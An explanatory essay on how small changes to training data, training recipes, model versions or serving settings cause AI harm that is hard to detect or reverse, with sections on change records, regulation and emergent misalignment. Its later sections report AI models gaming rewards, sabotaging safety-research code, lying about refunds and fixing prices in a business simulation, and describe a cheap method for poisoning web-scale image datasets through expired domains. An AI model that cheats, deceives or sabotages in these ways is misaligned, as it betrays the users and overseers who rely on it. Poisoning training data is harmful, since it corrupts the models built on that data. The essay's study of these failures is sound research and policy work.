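# Small changes to training data or AI models that cause harm which is hard to detect or undo

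## What counts as a small change, and how it can end in harm

AI developers constantly make small changes to their systems, such as cleaning a dataset, adjusting a training setting or swapping one model for a slightly newer one. Most of these changes do no harm. Occasionally, one alters a system's behaviour in situations that nobody tested, and the damage appears later in a model, product or decision that depends on what was changed. This downstream harm can be hard to detect, and reversing the change does not always repair it.

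The nonsense term "vegetative electron microscopy" is a well-documented case in which the damage stayed mild. The real technique is scanning electron microscopy. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced the term to two unrelated errors. When two 1950s papers from the journal *Bacteriological Reviews* were digitised, the process joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron microscopy" in the next. The term later appeared in the English captions and abstracts of two Iranian papers, from 2017 and 2019, probably through mistranslation, since the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

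A Russian chemist who looks for fraudulent research noticed the term in a published paper in 2022. Springer Nature retracted that paper two years later for a range of problems, according to Retraction Watch (2025), a news site that covers withdrawn research. Elsevier at first defended the wording in another paper because an editor accepted it as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", but later issued a correction. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers with the term.

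Snoswell and colleagues suspected that language models, programs that produce text by predicting it piece by piece, were now spreading the nonsense term. They gave several models snippets of the original 1950s papers to see how each would continue them. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, consistently produced the term. The later GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 did too, but the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. The researchers identified Common Crawl, a vast public collection of web pages, as the most likely source, based on what developers had disclosed about their training data. Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real* reports that they could do this only because OpenAI had named Common Crawl in its paper on GPT-3.

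This is decent evidence about the models but weaker evidence about the papers. The first two papers predate GPT-3, and most of the articles found in an early search had authors from Iran, so mistranslation may explain some of the later cases as well. The completion test also has a limit: a model that completes a phrase has probably met either that phrase or something close to it in training, but the test cannot show which. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers removed passages that a model had memorised from its training data and trained it again from scratch. The new model still completed some of those passages word for word. When the filter caught only exact copies, these included meaningful text, such as an entry from a plant catalogue. With stricter filters, more and more of them were predictable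 patterns.

No one could simply delete the term, either. Common Crawl contains millions of gigabytes of data, more than most researchers outside large companies can search. A keyword filter would catch the term but also discard every article that explains the mistake. Filtering the next model's data also wouldn't fix the models people already use.

### How developers make a model, and where a change gets in

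Developers build a language model in stages. The first and largest is pre-training, on a very large body of general text. The model predicts the next word or word fragment in a passage, and software compares the prediction with the real one and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs. Post-training is all the later training that shapes the model's behaviour. It includes fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and reinforcement learning, in which a reward signal scores the model's answers and training adjusts the weights to raise those scores.

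The resulting set of weights is one version of the model. A provider can offer it as a snapshot, which stays fixed, or behind an alias, a name that the provider can later point at a different version. Serving the model means running those weights for users with particular settings.

A change can enter at four places:

- The data: someone adds, removes, relabels or reformats training examples. The bad column scan belongs here.
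- The training recipe: someone alters the learning rate, the order of the examples, the number of passes over them or the reward signal, as OpenAI did in the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in 2025 for flattering users.
- The model version: an application moves from one snapshot to another, or a provider repoints an alias.
- The serving settings: the weights stay the same, but someone edits the standing instructions placed before each request, the amount of randomness in the output, the numerical precision of the calculation or a filter on the results.

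A change in the outside world can produce the same symptoms even when the AI system hasn't changed. *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with developers in India whose system for spotting traffic violations failed when weather shifted a camera slightly. Another interviewee's landslide detector compared images from before and after an event and mistook new houses and roads for landslides. Engineers use the word drift for any change over time in a system's inputs, outputs or accuracy, whether the cause is in the system or the outside world. Rollback, which means returning users to an earlier version, can help if the new version is at fault, but it does not reverse a change in the outside world.

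### What "small" measures

People call a change small by at least three yardsticks, and none of them puts a ceiling on how much behaviour can change.

A change can be small as a share of the training data. Two badly scanned papers are a tiny fraction of Common Crawl, yet they were apparently enough to teach several generations of models a false technical term. The number of copies of the error in the crawl is unknown, so the true share could be somewhat larger. The effect was narrow, as is typical of rare text. Such text can shape what a model learns about a topic that little other text covers, but it has almost no influence elsewhere. A small share of the data therefore limits a change's effect on a model's average behavior much more than its effect on one topic.

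A change can also be measured by how much it alters the model's weights. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) reports that a handful of weights are critical in two OLMo models, which have roughly one billion and seven billion weights. In Google's Gemma-2-9B-it, however, setting the weights at the largest-magnitude positions to zero was harmless. So the effect of a change can depend far more on which weights it alters than on its size.

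Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, reached a compatible result by comparing whole networks. They measured the straight-line distance between two sets of weights, $\theta$ and $\theta'$, and also the "barrier" between them:

$$B = \max_{0<\alpha<1}\left[\ell(\alpha\theta + (1-\alpha)\theta') - \alpha\,\ell(\theta) - (1-\alpha)\,\ell(\theta')\right]$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to lower. The barrier is the largest rise in loss across all blends of the two networks, where $\alpha$ is the blending proportion. A high barrier indicates that training has led the networks to different solutions. Distance and barrier rose together in small image classifiers but had little or no relation in fine-tuned language models, so a reviewer can infer little from the fact that the weights moved only a short distance.

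Release decisions most often depend on the change in an average score. Suppose an old version answers 900 of 1,000 test questions correctly and a new one answers 905. That half-percentage-point gain could come from fixing five answers and breaking none, or from fixing 45 and breaking 40. In the second case, the churn, which is the share of cases where the two versions give different outputs, is at least 8.5%. The 40 broken answers are called negative flips, and if they all concern one drug or one dialect, the people affected will not see an improvement.

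### Why the harm stays hidden and outlasts the fix

Averages hide damage in small groups of cases, and a test can miss those cases entirely. If a fault appears in one request out of 10,000, a random test of 1,000 requests has about a 10% chance of including an example. In a service with ten million requests a day, the fault will occur about a thousand times daily. Testers can also easily miss side effects, which are changes in behaviour outside the subject that the training data was meant to affect, because they mostly look at that subject. A backdoor, which is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, is even harder to find because the tester does not know the trigger.

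Sometimes the correct answer is known too late to help. It may take years to learn whether a borrower repays or a disease progresses. Sambasivan and colleagues found that the slowest data problems took two to three years to emerge, almost always after the system was in use.

Missing records then slow the search for a cause. Developers often lack a full record of the data, models and training steps used to make a model, known as its lineage. They may also lack a record of what depends on the model. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) uses the term "undeclared consumers" for systems that take a model's output as their input without the model's owners knowing. An engineer who changes the model cannot warn the people who run these systems, because the engineer does not know they depend on it.

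The first obstacle to undoing the harm is that models and their output get copied. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can download them and fine-tune new models from them. Rolling back the original model doesn't change those new models. Model output also ends up on the web, where developers later collect training data. *The Ghost Couple* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) reports that the invented experts Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen appear in hundreds of independently produced AI-generated documents, in roles from volcano expert to academic co-author. Withdrawing one model would not remove those pages.

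Unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had never been used, but it cannot reverse decisions people have already made with the model's help. A healthcare developer in West Africa told Sambasivan and colleagues that a missed diagnosis from an eye-disease model could leave a patient blind.

Correcting an error can also cause harm. Sculley and colleagues describe an input signal that has been slightly miscalibrated for a long time. A model trained on that signal will have adapted to the error, so quietly fixing the signal may break the model.

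### Early statements of the idea

The best-known slogan for this idea, "Changing Anything Changes Everything", comes from Sculley and colleagues, engineers at Google. They considered a model that combines many inputs, $x_1$ to $x_n$. Training sets the weight of each input in light of all the others, so if the values of $x_1$ shift, the best weights for the other $n-1$ inputs may shift too. Adding or removing an input can have the same effect. They extended the principle to learning settings, sampling methods, data selection and nearly every other adjustment.

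A local improvement can therefore make the whole worse. When several models vote, the combination works well partly because their mistakes differ. Improving one model can lower the group's accuracy if its remaining mistakes coincide with those of the others. Sculley and colleagues were reporting engineering experience and ran no experiment. They were also more careful than the slogan suggests, writing that the other weights *may* change, which leaves open how often and by how much. They also described inputs that a team could remove with no loss.

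Between May and July 2020, Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed 53 AI practitioners: 23 in India, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West African countries. All worked on high-stakes uses such as cancer detection, lending and landslide warning. The researchers looked for "data cascades", in which a problem with data causes compounding harmful effects downstream. By their count, 92% of the practitioners had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a given project.

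| Source of the cascade | Share of practitioners |
|---|---|
| Contact with a messy, changing physical world | 54.7% |
| Too little expertise in the field of application | 43.4% |
| Conflicting incentives between partners | 32.1% |
| Poor documentation across organisations | 20.8% |

The 92% is a poor estimate of how common cascades are across the industry. The researchers recruited through developer communities, professional networks, personal contacts and referrals from participants. They asked directly about the downstream effects of data, then derived the percentages by coding what people reported about their own work. This method is still sound for learning what cascades look like. Many of the cascades also began with a condition present from the start, such as dust-free training images for a camera that would later gather dust, so nobody had changed anything. The finding about timing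 applies best to small changes. In *Data Cascades in Machine Learning* (2021), Sambasivan stresses that cascades often start when a team defines and collects its data, and that early intervention can prevent them.

### Whether the butterfly comparison holds

In *The Butterfly Effect in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Ferrara (2023) borrowed an image from the meteorologist Edward Lorenz's work on weather to argue that slightly skewed data could lead to large and unpredictable unfairness, for example through feedback loops. The paper is conceptual, and its real-world cases are poor examples of this effect. They are face recognition with higher error rates for darker-skinned and female subjects, a health algorithm that used past costs as a stand-in for medical need, and a recruiting tool trained on ten years of mostly male résumés. Each involves a large, systematic skew with a fairly predictable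 result, and none includes a comparison of a system before and after a small change.

Chaos theory makes a stricter claim, that two nearly identical starting points in a chaotic system separate exponentially, roughly as $d(t) \approx d(0)\,e^{\lambda t}$ with $\lambda$ above zero. Kwok and colleagues tested this in neural networks. They trained a network to a chosen point, made two copies, and nudged the weights of one. They then trained both with identical data and identical randomness, so any later difference had to come from the nudge. In small image classifiers, changing a single weight at the very start of training was enough to send the copies to different solutions. The same nudges had much less effect only 0.5% of the way through training. After the halfway point, only very large nudges, about a tenth of the scale of the initial weights, left a measurable loss barrier between the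 copies.

Pre-trained models were far more stable than fresh ones, which is reassuring because most everyday changes start from a pre-trained model. In some fine-tuning tasks for language models, however, longer pre-training made the result more sensitive to a small change. The distance between the copies did not grow exponentially in the experiments that tracked it, and the copies that diverged generally ended with similar overall performance. The divergence could still matter to a user if it changed the model's output for their particular case.

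So the butterfly effect describes the first moments of training fairly well, but it is misleading for most of what follows. None of these works counts the small changes that caused no harm, so they can't be used to calculate a rate of harm per change. When a small change does have a lasting effect, ordinary learning often explains it better than chaos does. For example, GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", most likely because its training data contained the error, and a tester who knew which passage to type could reproduce it on demand.

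## Recording a change and deciding how much review it needs

A team can only review changes it knows about, and many changes leave no obvious trace. For example, someone can overwrite a training file without renaming it, or edit a prompt in a web form. A change record describes the system before and after the change in enough detail for another person to rebuild both versions.

### What a usable record contains

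*One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (Choi, Kang and Ahn, 2026) uses the term "model recipe" for everything that determines the outcome of training apart from chance. It covers the base model, the training data, the training procedure and its settings, the software, and a note of which random choices vary between runs. For a system that learns from a reward signal, the record should also include how the reward is calculated. Changing the reward from 80% correctness and 20% customer rating to an even split changes what the model learns, even though the data and code stay the same. The record should also include any model that wrote, filtered or graded the training data, because a new version of the grader changes the reward even if the team's own files stay the same.

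For the running system, the record needs the prompt, the serving settings and the name of a snapshot rather than an alias.

Files need a cryptographic hash as well as a name to identify them. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any length into a code of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same code, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same code. For example, the code for "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the code for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. A reviewer who stored the approved dataset's code can compute it again before training to check that the dataset hasn't changed.

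A mismatch shows that the file has changed, but not how it changed or whether the change matters. Even putting the same examples in a new order causes one. Hashing each example separately as well solves most of this, because comparing the two lists of hashes shows which examples someone added or removed. A match shows only that this is the approved file, so a bad file that a reviewer approved will still match.

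Suppose a shop made its support assistant by fine-tuning a downloaded model on 12,000 past conversations. The shop changes its refund policy, so the team adds 400 conversations about the new rules and trains again.

| Item | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | March 2026 snapshot, weights file 7be1… | Same |
| Training data | 12,000 conversations, file 41c9… | 12,400 conversations, file e80a… |
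| Reward signal | 80% correct policy (graded by model G, version 3), 20% customer rating | Same |
| Training settings | One pass, learning rate 0.00001, library version 4.2 | Same |
| Prompt | Version 18 | Version 19, mentions the new policy |
| Serving settings | Low randomness, 8-bit weights, abuse filter on | Same |
| Systems that use the output | Refund queue, weekly complaints report | Same |
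| Expected effect | | Correct answers about refunds, nothing else |
| Version to restore if it fails | | The "before" column, all of it |

The table shows, before training starts, that the team is changing the prompt and the data together. If the refund answers go wrong, the team will have to test the two changes separately to find the cause.

Published records contain much less than this. In October 2026, Choi and colleagues sampled from the 5,000 most downloaded fine-tuned language models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They read the documentation of the top 100 and of 200 chosen at random. In the random group, 65% of the documents listed the training settings and 56% listed the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. Only three reported results from more than one training run. None in either group reported how often training fails.

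That gap matters because following a recipe exactly doesn't guarantee the same model. Choi and colleagues trained the language model RoBERTa-large 59 times to detect invented answers, changing only the random seed. The average score was 0.884, but 12 runs scored below the pass mark of 0.70. Their recipe for another model, BERT-base, failed in none of 59 runs on question-answering data but in 20 of 29 runs on dialogue data. Most of these experiments used relatively small models and a single kind of task, so I wouldn't expect the same failure rates with other models or tasks.

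 The lesson for record-keeping is sturdier: new data makes a new recipe, and the record should count every run, including the discarded ones.

Copies of the model saved during training are also worth keeping. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) includes a sample report on a fine-tuned model whose rate of recommending urgent medical care fell from 29.0% to 10.8%. Nobody had analysed the intermediate copies, so the report does not identify when in training the drop began.

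### Datasets that change after approval

A fingerprint needs a fixed file, but several well-known image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions. Each user downloads the images separately, so an engineer may train on different images from the ones a reviewer approved.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, measured how much the images in web-scale datasets change over time. They had the original images from Conceptual Captions 3M, a dataset of 3.3 million pictures first downloaded in 2018. By 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million were identical to the originals. In LAION-400M, which lists about 400 million images, they found 183 million modified images less than a year after release. Websites often resize and re-encode pictures, and the researchers found nothing malicious when they sampled a few thousand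 of the affected domains.

When the registration lapses on a domain that hosts a dataset's images, a stranger can buy the domain and serve different images under the old captions. Carlini and colleagues calculated that less than $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset they priced. They found no evidence that anyone had done so.

The researchers proposed that a dataset's maintainer publish a SHA-256 hash for every image, so that the download software can discard any image that doesn't match. The maintainers of six datasets adopted this, and the researchers added the check as an option in the most popular download tool. But applying it to Conceptual Captions 3M would discard 1.8 million of the 2.9 million images still available, many of which may be fine. A looser check would accept resized images, but an attacker could design an image to pass it.

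A team can avoid this loss by storing the copy it reviewed and training on it, if storage costs, privacy and copyright allow. But a stored copy can also preserve bad edits. Wikipedia's editors often remove vandalism within minutes, but if the site takes its periodic snapshot before they do, the vandalism stays in that snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues estimated that waiting a day before finalising each page would catch 90% of bad edits, compared with 50% for a five-minute wait.

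### How regulators sort changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets manufacturers largely settle in advance how much review a change needs, using a "predetermined change control plan". The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and their likely impact. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application to sell the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application for each one.

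A plan might cover retraining scan-reading software on images from new scanners and set a minimum accuracy that each new version must reach. Using the same software to look for a different disease would fall outside that plan. The FDA first issued this guidance in December 2024, and the current version dates from August 2025, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025).

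The EU's AI Act has a related rule for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education and medicine. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If another company makes such a change, it takes on the provider's duties. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider specified and assessed beforehand do not count as substantial modifications.

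This definition can be hard to apply. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, considers a retailer that uses software to rank job applicants. If the retailer also starts using it to judge employees for promotion, and adds video analysis, the change is probably substantial. It is much less clear whether three other changes are substantial, though each could affect who gets an interview: retraining the software on the past year's applications, lowering the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings menu, or receiving an update with a new underlying model.

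CERRE points to the EU's general product guidance, under which software updates and repairs can count as maintenance if they don't affect compliance. Even after a substantial modification, the guidance doesn't require the provider to repeat tests on unaffected parts. But the Act sets no numerical threshold between maintenance and substantial modification. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* notes that even the fall in urgent-care recommendations from 29.0% to 10.8% would still require a legal judgement about which category applies.

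Providers have some time to work this out, because the high-risk obligations do not apply yet. They were postponed by an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The obligations will apply from 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and from 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification.

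General-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, come under different obligations, which the European Commission has had the power to enforce with fines since 2 August 2026. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. These models have no single intended purpose to compare a change against, so the indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

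If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations for models in the systemic-risk class and a third of $10^{23}$ for the rest. A new provider generally has to document only the modification, but one that changes a systemic-risk model this much takes on all the duties for that class. Under these guidelines, the original provider's own updates never create a new model, but the provider must keep the documentation current. The guidelines set out how the Commission intends to enforce the Act and are not legally binding.

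### Where size thresholds fail

The one-third threshold is far higher than the computation used to train the shop's support assistant. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of training text, so a run that updates all the weights of the same model reaches the threshold when it uses about a third as much text as the original training. If the base model learned from 15 trillion word fragments, the threshold is 5 trillion. The shop's 12,400 conversations, at 400 fragments each, come to about 5 million, or one millionth of the threshold.

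A run of that size can still change behaviour widely. In emergent misalignment, for example, fine-tuning a model on a narrow subject such as insecure code makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. A prompt edit or a weaker output filter uses no training computation, so measuring computation misses it. The share of data changed is also an unreliable guide. When Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in a local copy of LAION-400M, 0.00025% of the total, the trained model misclassified the targeted image 60% of the time.

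The Commission's threshold determines who must take on a provider's duties. The Commission acknowledged that computation is "an imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, and it expected few modifications to meet the threshold at present. A team would be mistaken to assume that a modification below the threshold is safe to release without testing.

Measuring behaviour directly is an obvious alternative. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's research centre, propose scoring the original and modified models on several broad capabilities and adding up the differences:

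$$d(C_o, C_a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} |C_{o,i} - C_{a,i}|$$

Here $C_{o,i}$ is the original model's score on capability $i$ and $C_{a,i}$ is the altered model's score. This measure would catch a broad change that used little computation. It could easily miss a model that knows as much medicine as before but recommends urgent care less often, because the model's behavior has changed but its capabilities have not. Comparing answers question by question is more sensitive to narrow changes, but the result depends heavily on which questions the tester picks. Pacchiardi and colleagues leave the cut-off to policymakers.

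They also say they know of no technique for predicting from the amount of fine-tuning how far a model's behaviour could change, and they doubt that one will appear soon. A change control plan for a fine-tuned model therefore has to specify tests that each new version must pass, rather than rely on a promise to make only small changes.

Reviewing every change in full isn't realistic either. Choi and colleagues calculate that it takes 22 training runs, all successful, to show with 90% confidence that a recipe fails at most one time in ten, and 459 to show with 99% confidence that it fails at most one time in a hundred. A team that retrains every week could not do that for each update, and fixes for dangerous answers would have to wait in the same queue as minor changes, such as a new greeting.

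### Sorting by what the system is used for

The alternative is to base the amount of review on the decisions that depend on the system. A one-line prompt edit in a tool that suggests drug doses would then get more scrutiny than a complete retraining of a film recommender. Review under FDA rules and the high-risk part of the AI Act already works roughly this way, starting with the product's use and then turning to whether the provider planned the change.

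*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) applies the idea to companies that build on a language model they don't control. The company writes a "production contract", a list of measurable requirements. It then groups its tests by the kind of harm a failure would cause and scores each group separately. A "compatibility gate" holds back a model update for review if any group misses its requirement, even if other groups score better than before. In the paper's example of a coding assistant, database code must pass more than 95% of its tests, structured output must always follow the required format, and security checks must find no violations.

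In a small trial, they wrote 25 prompts covering login functions, data validation and structured output, then ran each three to five times on several of Anthropic's Claude models through the public web interface. Login and database code stayed stable between versions, while structured output changed more. One model returned code in the wrong programming language, and another wrapped its answers in extra information that a receiving program might not expect. Under the same model name, a database function passed every test one day and failed one the next. The researchers suspected an unannounced change by the provider, but ordinary randomness could also explain it.

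The trial suggests the method is workable but doesn't show how well it performs. Chishti and colleagues set their thresholds by intuition and reported no overall scores to compare the separate groups against. Five runs are also very few, since a fault that appears in one run out of ten has a 59% chance of appearing in none of them. The researchers wrote the prompts around failures they expected, so the tests offer no assurance about other failures.

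Sorting by use can also fail when other systems use the output of the one under review. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital where one AI system scores patients' surgical risk. A second uses the score to suggest anaesthetic doses, and a third uses it to set alarm thresholds on the ward. The maker of the scoring system recalibrates it under an approved plan, and its accuracy improves for elderly patients. But a "high" score now means something slightly different, so the ward alarms may perform worse even though nobody has changed them. A reviewer can catch this only if the record lists the systems that use the output.

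What a change will be used for is still a better starting point than its size for deciding how deeply to test it, provided that every change also gets a short, fixed set of tests on unrelated subjects to catch side effects. The shop's 400 new conversations are a small change, but they affect whether customers get their money back, so the refund tests should be thorough. If the change were an urgent safety fix, the team could first test the affected behaviour and check for the most serious harms, then release the fix and complete the other tests afterwards.

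## How ordinary training data changes behaviour outside its subject

Fine-tuning a model on one subject can change its answers on another because the same weights produce both. A standard approximation gives the effect of one small training step. Let $x$ be a training example, $z$ a question and answer on some other subject, and $\ell$ the loss. Then

$$\Delta\ell(z) \approx -\eta\,\nabla\ell(x)\cdot\nabla\ell(z)$$

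Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and $\nabla\ell$ lists how the loss responds to a tiny increase in each weight. Multiplying the lists for $x$ and $z$ entry by entry and adding the results gives a positive number if training on either example would change the weights in similar ways. In that case, learning $x$ also makes the answer in $z$ more likely. If the two lists are mostly unrelated, the sum is close to zero and the step barely affects $z$.

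Two examples can overlap in this way even if they are about different subjects. When the shop's support assistant learns to refuse late refund requests, some of the weight changes may make it more likely to refuse any request, including one to explain a recipe.

A set of examples also usually fits more than one rule. Suppose the assistant turns the customer down in most of the shop's 400 new conversations. An assistant applying the new policy would give those refusals, but so would one that turned down every request for money or every customer who complained. The examples alone can't teach the model which rule the team intended, and the team may find out which one it learned only when a customer makes a request that the rules would handle differently.

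### Accidental patterns in ordinary data

Developers assemble post-training data from many datasets, each meant to teach one behaviour. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed that a model can learn to associate the behaviour with an accidental feature of the dataset, such as its vocabulary or formatting. They studied Tülu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 developed by the research institute Ai2. Ai2 released all of Tülu 3's training data, about 940,000 examples.

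One of the datasets used to train Tülu 3 has about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to challenge a user's false assumptions. Around 250 of them ask when someone invented something they did not invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. Tülu 3 learned to reject questions in this format even when the assumption was true. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it wrongly denied that he invented it.

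To check the cause, Murray and colleagues trained new models with different numbers of these examples. The models rejected fewer true facts when the researchers removed these examples or added examples of accepting true facts. Every version still rejected more than 90% of the false claims, so the models kept the intended skill. Leaving out the rest of the 11,000 prompts made the models reject even fewer true facts, which suggests that the wider dataset had made the model more inclined to contradict people in general.

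The 250 examples are less than 0.03% of the training data. A similarly small set of 220 prompts about Tülu 3's own identity was enough to make the model sometimes claim that Ai2 had also made other companies' models. Tülu 3 also wrote unrequested code in reply to formally worded questions. The formal word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, with 85% of those uses in a single coding dataset.

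These habits can lower test scores. One mathematics dataset often combines LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, with answers that call a Python tool. Tülu 3 has no access to that tool and can invent its output. When the researchers added LaTeX to questions without changing their meaning, attempts to use the tool rose by 50% and accuracy fell. The habit persisted after later reinforcement learning on mathematics. In another test, the researchers reformatted 1,500 logic questions to look like Tülu 3's data-extraction exercises. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy fell by 14%, while a comparison model, Qwen2-7B, barely changed.

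Commercial models have similar faults. When asked whether 5+8=13, Claude Haiku 4.5 said this was incorrect, then gave 13 as the correct answer. Murray and colleagues built a program that searches for prompts that trigger a chosen fault and keeps the worst ones. Among the 75 prompts it kept for each model, unjustified contradiction appeared in 52% for Haiku 4.5, 23% for GPT-5.1 and 9% for Claude Opus 4.5. Ordinary users would see far lower rates, because these prompts were selected for triggering the fault. But the faults didn't depend on exact wording. In most of the experiments, reworded prompts still triggered them tens of percent of the time. The training data of these commercial models is private, so the faults are firmly linked to particular datasets only for Tülu 3.

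### Emergent misalignment

A model is misaligned when it behaves against the intentions of its developers and users, for example by deceiving them. In 2025 Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming exchanges in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and did not mention them. They then asked it questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including praise for enslaving humanity, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Their paper later appeared in *Nature* as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026).

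*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) also describes a control experiment in which researchers kept the insecure code in the training data but changed the requests so that the user wanted it for a security course. With this version, the broad misalignment largely disappeared. The code was nearly identical in both datasets, so the apparent intention behind it must have mattered.

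Other researchers have since produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. One dataset contains only harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. In related work from 2025, Betley and colleagues trained a model on outdated bird names, which a reviewer checking for dangerous content would not flag. The model began to answer unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century.

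The size of the effect varies a lot. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) used the same eight questions and found that an OLMo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. The rate was 27.7% for a different model and test in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. In the experiments in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), the original questions almost always drew the most misaligned answers, so rates based on them probably overstate how often users would see such answers. The same paper found that misalignment usually rose as the model fitted its training data more closely. Changing the training schedule made little difference, and the gaps between runs shrank as the researchers sampled more answers.

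Superficial features of the data can matter too. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the results were highly sensitive to the length of the training responses, enough to distort a conclusion about whether the damage was permanent. Some apparent misalignment could also be incompetence, or behaviour the model already had. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) therefore measures the change from the original model across eight kinds of bad behaviour, compares each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one, and reports coherence and capability separately. This is much better than using a single misalignment score after training.

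Most of these datasets are artificial. A company is unlikely to fine-tune its assistant on thousands of pieces of bad medical advice and nothing else. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic came closer to ordinary practice in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They studied reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the intended task, for example by making a program's tests pass while leaving the program broken.

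Researchers first gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training. When the model learned to cheat, it also behaved worse elsewhere, and in some tests it sabotaged code meant for safety research. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable largely prevented the wider misbehaviour, even though the model kept cheating. This matches the result with the security course. The setting was partly staged, because the researchers supplied the cheating methods and chose tasks they knew the model could cheat on.

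### Claude Opus 4.7 and the cost of removing the cause

One commercial example is Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic trained in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents, meaning other AI systems that try to cheat it. When Anthropic released the next version, Opus 4.8, in May 2026, it disclosed in that model's *System Card* (2026), a report on its testing, that this training had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty". Anthropic left the training out of Opus 4.8.

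The disclosure explains a result on Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by the company Andon Labs in which a model runs a vending-machine business to make as much money as possible. Earlier Claude models had formed price cartels and lied about paying refunds. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often, and did none of the other things.

Opus 4.8 was also much worse at business. It sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". Opus 4.7 bargained suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. Anthropic attributes the weaker results to Opus 4.8 being easier to scam and worse at negotiating, and presents both as consequences of removing the training, which also removed the harm.

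The missing training probably doesn't account for the whole drop in earnings. Andon Labs had run Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting, where it used about five times as much reasoning text as Opus 4.7. The simulation condenses a model's history whenever the history outgrows the space available. This happened more than twice as often for Opus 4.8, so the model may have lost track of earlier events. At a lower effort setting, Opus 4.8 did much better but still earned less than Opus 4.7.

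The training also may not explain all of the earlier misconduct. Opus 4.6 and another model, Mythos Preview, had behaved in similar ways, but Anthropic mentioned the training only in connection with Opus 4.7. Andon Labs noticed that when Opus 4.8 declined to act unethically, its written reasoning seemed to be about possible penalties rather than right and wrong. Its better conduct in the simulation may therefore not carry over to a setting with no visible penalty.

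Opus 4.8 was more honest in several other tests. It was around four times less likely than Opus 4.7 to let flaws in its own code pass without comment, according to Anthropic's release announcement, *Claude Opus 4.8*. In a test where the data contained errors, it never reported a false result. When an operator had given it a human persona and a user asked whether it was human, it admitted to being an AI 97% of the time, about as often as Opus 4.7.

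Comparing the two versions can't show whether removing the business training caused these gains, because the versions also differ in other ways. Isolating the effect of that removal would take two models trained identically except for the business data, and Anthropic published no such comparison. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, partly credits the gains to that change, but Anthropic makes no such claim for these tests.

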